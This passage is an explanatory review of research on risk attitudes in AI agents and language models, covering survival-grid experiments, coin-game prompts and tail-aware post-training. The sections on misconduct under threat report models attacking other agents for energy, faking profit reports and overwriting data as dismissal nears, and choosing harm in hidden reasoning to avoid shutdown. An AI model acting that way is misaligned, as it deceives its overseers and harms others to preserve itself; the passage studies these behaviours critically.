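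| Training method | Average episode length (maximum 150 steps) |
|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115 |
| Fear threshold 0.25 | 129 |
| Fear threshold 0.60 | 135 |
| Fear threshold 0.95 | 108 |
| Earlier method with single images | 61 |

The lower two thresholds kept the agent alive longer, but all the agents earned almost nothing from the task. The designers set the threshold, like the risk limit of a safety critic, and each value required new training. The experiment doesn't show a single trained agent changing its choices as it gets closer to the street.

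The last row of the table is more relevant to the theory. The earlier method used a signal meant to produce fear of death, but it made a trained deep agent die sooner. It subtracted a little reward almost all the time, so the agent lost reward by staying alive but not by dying. Sanchez and colleagues say the episodes were short because the agent did best by ending them. Chen's agent has the same incentive in decline if the penalty for failure is smaller than the loss from carrying on.

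### Language models and the coin game

Researchers can test language models on a game without training them on it, because the models can read the rules. In the coin game with 1 dollar, an agent with limited liability should pick the risky coin if three rounds are left and the safe coin if ten are left. An appendix to *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* reports how five models answered. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The other two were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

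When the models had three rounds left and were allowed to think as long as they needed, the three reasoning models chose the risky coin and the other two chose the safe one. With ten rounds left, all five chose the safe coin. The reasoning models also chose the safe coin in a three-round game when the researchers told them to answer quickly and intuitively. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that models exploit limited liability only if they reason enough to notice it.

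The printed answers support this only in part. For three rounds, o3 gave expected final wealths of 6.88 and 6.50 dollars, which match the exact solution, and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked backwards correctly from the last round. Claude mentioned a careful calculation but didn't show one. The ten-round derivation mentioned earlier, which counts the full loss, is also Gemini's. When losses are counted that way, the safe coin is better in a game of any length, including three rounds, where it would have scored 3 against 1. So the extra rounds alone don't explain why Gemini changed coins, because it also changed how it counted losses.

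Both readings fit the prompt, in which the player must "pay up" 10 dollars after a lost flip and play stops when the money runs out, because it doesn't specify whether the player still owes the rest. If the debt remains, the safe coin is right in every version, and the models that chose it over three rounds were correct. The hurried answers are also ambiguous, because a model that answers "safe" whenever it hasn't done the calculation would give the same replies.

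Jarne Ornia and colleagues say they did not aim for statistically significant results. They tested five models on a handful of prompts, and newer models have since replaced all five. The budget was always 1 dollar, so the trials can't show whether a model's risk-taking switches as the budget changes. They do show that some reasoning models of 2025 could solve a small limited-liability problem when the prompt gave the odds and asked for the highest expected return. A model working on a long task would first have to notice that it faces such a problem.

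### Misconduct under threat

Other researchers have put language models under threat of death or dismissal. The results are often disturbing, but most concern what a model will do to others, not which lottery it chooses.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), models controlled agents on a grid where moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1. Agents died when they ran out of energy. The prompt described these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive. In one experiment, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

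An attack killed the other agent and took its energy, which could give the attacker about 20 more steps. Like the last gamble of Chen's agent in decline, it postpones an otherwise certain failure. But the rules attach no chance of failure to the attack, so a model that attacks is ruthless without accepting a wider spread of outcomes. All trials began with the same 20 units, and the percentages suggest only six trials per condition. Adding one sentence that called the situation a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%, although the energy and the rules stayed the same. That change is larger than most effects of a budget would be.

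In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the path led through poison and the prompt warned that stepping on it meant death soon afterwards, their compliance fell to 33%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. This shows whether models follow an instruction when doing so means near-certain death, which again isn't a choice between lotteries. The experiment could have tested such a choice by making the poison fatal with a stated probability and varying the agent's energy.

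A financial experiment by Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, looks more like threshold behaviour. A model managed a company's accounts and reported each year's result to the board. The instructions said that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal, and that nobody might be checking its work. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. Four models went through the five years five times each:

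| Year | Company's result | Reports with a faked profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 of 20 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 of 20 |
| 2022 | First loss | 7 of 20 |
| 2023 | Second loss | 10 of 20 |
| 2024 | Third loss | 14 of 20 |

The models faked more reports as dismissal came closer, and they often overwrote the original data too. This could be a gamble on not being caught, which becomes more attractive as honest reporting becomes more likely to end the job, but the experiment can't confirm that. The models weren't told the odds of detection, and they had no loss to hide in profitable years. A model that had already lied about 2022 may also have faked its 2023 report to keep the two consistent. Comparing reports of the same loss with and without a threat of dismissal, and after one or three earlier losses, would separate these explanations.

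Lu and colleagues then wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system can accept its own shutdown or save itself by harming others. Each of 20 models had to produce one line of thought for the user and a hidden one that would guide its real action. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 1% of cases in the visible version and 93% in the hidden one. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose it in the hidden version, but declined to answer in 68% of cases. A request for hidden thoughts may encourage a model to play a sinister character, so these figures are weak evidence about what it would really do. In these scenarios "risky" means harmful to society, so a risky act can have a less variable outcome than an honest one.

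### Are a model's risk attitudes stable?

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) measured risk-taking more directly in six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and in 100 people. All of them flew a simulated drone through wind, assigned urgency levels to patients and invested money. In each task, the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a scale from 1 (cautious) to 5 (aggressive). The researchers fitted a curve to these pairs and took its average height as the measure of risk attitude. Two models that give the same danger ratings but differ in how aggressively they act therefore get different scores.

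All the models became more cautious as they rated the danger higher. Five of the six ranked in the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception: it was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others was only 0.33, which could easily be chance with six models. The perfect agreement among the other five is weaker evidence because it excludes the one model that disagreed. The models covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did.

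In the drone task, participants rated the danger after the flight. A model that had steered cautiously might then have rated the conditions as dangerous to match its steering, so the curve for this task may not describe how perceived danger affects decisions.

The drone's flight ended if its battery ran out. But every flight began at 100%, each step used 1%, and the goal was 19 columns away, so the battery would rarely have forced a difficult choice. Sun and colleagues varied the wind, obstacles and drift rather than the battery. Their result is compatible with a switching point at low charge or with none, because one model can stay bolder than another while both become bolder as the battery drains. If a model's attitude to risk stayed the same at 100% and 10% charge, that would be evidence against the kind of adjustment the Bellman equation requires.

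### Training a model to check first

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, try to change a model's behaviour, which these studies take as given. They consider agents that carry out harmless requests with software tools. An agent asked to free up disk space, for example, can delete files at once or first find out whether anyone needs them. Checking takes a little time in every run, while deleting at once usually works but occasionally does irreversible damage.

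Let δ be the cost of a check, p the probability of a hidden hazard and Δ the loss if the agent runs into it. An agent that maximises average reward should check if δ is at most p·Δ. Under the entropic risk measure with risk aversion κ, it should check if

δ ≤ (1/κ)·ln(1 − p + p·e^(κΔ))

With a loss of 1.5, a hazard in 10% of runs and κ = 2, a check is worth up to 0.15 to the risk-neutral agent and about 0.53 to the risk-averse one. If a check costs 0.3, only the risk-averse agent will make it. The formula also gives the hazard probability at which each agent switches to checking. At a cost of 0.3, this is 20% for the risk-neutral agent and about 4.3% for the risk-averse one.

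Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each result and divides by the standard deviation. The outcome, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did in that attempt. Tail-aware post-training (TAP) adds a step. If zᵢ is the standardised reward of attempt i and G is the number of attempts, then

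wᵢ = e^(−2zᵢ) / Σ e^(−2zⱼ), and the advantage is 1 − G·wᵢ

so the worst attempts in a group get by far the largest weights. The effect is easy to see in a group of 32 attempts with the rewards of the example above, in which half of the attempts check first and two of the others run into the hazard:

| Attempt | Number | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks first | 16 | 0.7 | −0.16 | 0.98 |
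| Acts at once, no harm | 14 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Acts at once, harm | 2 | −0.5 | −3.54 | −14.83 |
| Average for acting at once | 16 | 0.81 | 0.16 | −0.98 |

GRPO encourages the model to act immediately, while TAP encourages it to check first. Under TAP, a check and a lucky shortcut get almost the same credit, so the penalty for checking matters little compared with the two disasters.

Standardising the rewards keeps the pressure from fading as the attempts become more alike, but it also makes the agent's risk aversion depend on the group. The rewards in the table have a standard deviation of 0.36, so TAP behaves here as if κ were about 5.6 instead of 2. Dividing every reward and loss by a hundred would leave the advantages unchanged, so an agent may learn to be as careful about a trivial mistake as about a serious one.

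Dong and colleagues tested the method on two sets of tasks with hidden hazards. The table shows the percentage of hazardous runs in which the agent did harm:

| Model | SafeTask: before training | GRPO | TAP | CAPE-Bench: before training | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 66.5 | 31.2 | 86.3 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 81.6 | 34.4 | 86.1 | 27.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 56.9 | 50.6 | 98.6 | 25.4 |

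Training with GRPO made every model more dangerous, while training with TAP made every model safer. The TAP models still completed most of the harmless tasks, so they had not simply stopped acting. But on SafeTask they caused harm in more than half of the hazardous runs. The models are small, and most of the figures come from a single training run.

Dong and colleagues had simple learners choose between investments using US returns from 1927 to 2025. The GRPO learner picked the stock market, which returned an average of 12.2% a year, while the more cautious TAP learner picked Treasury bills, which returned 3.3%. Many long-term savers would prefer stocks. When the same option was best both on average and in the worst cases, both learners found it.

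TAP's objective moves the point at which checking becomes worthwhile, but the results don't show a switch within one trained model. On CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B asked for permission in almost every run, which is sensible if a request gives no clue about the hazard, but is a fixed behavior. The main results are averages over many tasks, so they don't show whether a trained model checks more often when a hazard is more likely or a check is less burdensome.

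In one comparison, Dong and colleagues kept GRPO, which is risk-neutral, and multiplied the penalty for harm by eight. In SafeTask, the original penalty for a typical disaster was 0.70 and a typical hazard occurs in 8% of runs, so the increase lowers the expected reward for acting at once by about 0.39. Before the increase, acting at once had an expected reward 0.03 to 0.30 higher than the best safe method. An agent that maximised average reward should therefore have switched to the safe method on a typical task, but the trained models still did harm in 94% to 96% of hazardous runs.

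Dong and colleagues attribute this to the standardisation, which stops a larger penalty from having a proportionally larger effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because standardising a group doesn't change which choice has the higher average reward in it. With the eightfold penalty, the group in the table would favour checking under GRPO as well. The models rarely checked before training and trained for only 40 steps, so there may have been too few successful checks to learn from. Whatever the cause, ordinary reward-maximising training didn't produce a switch that would have raised the average reward.
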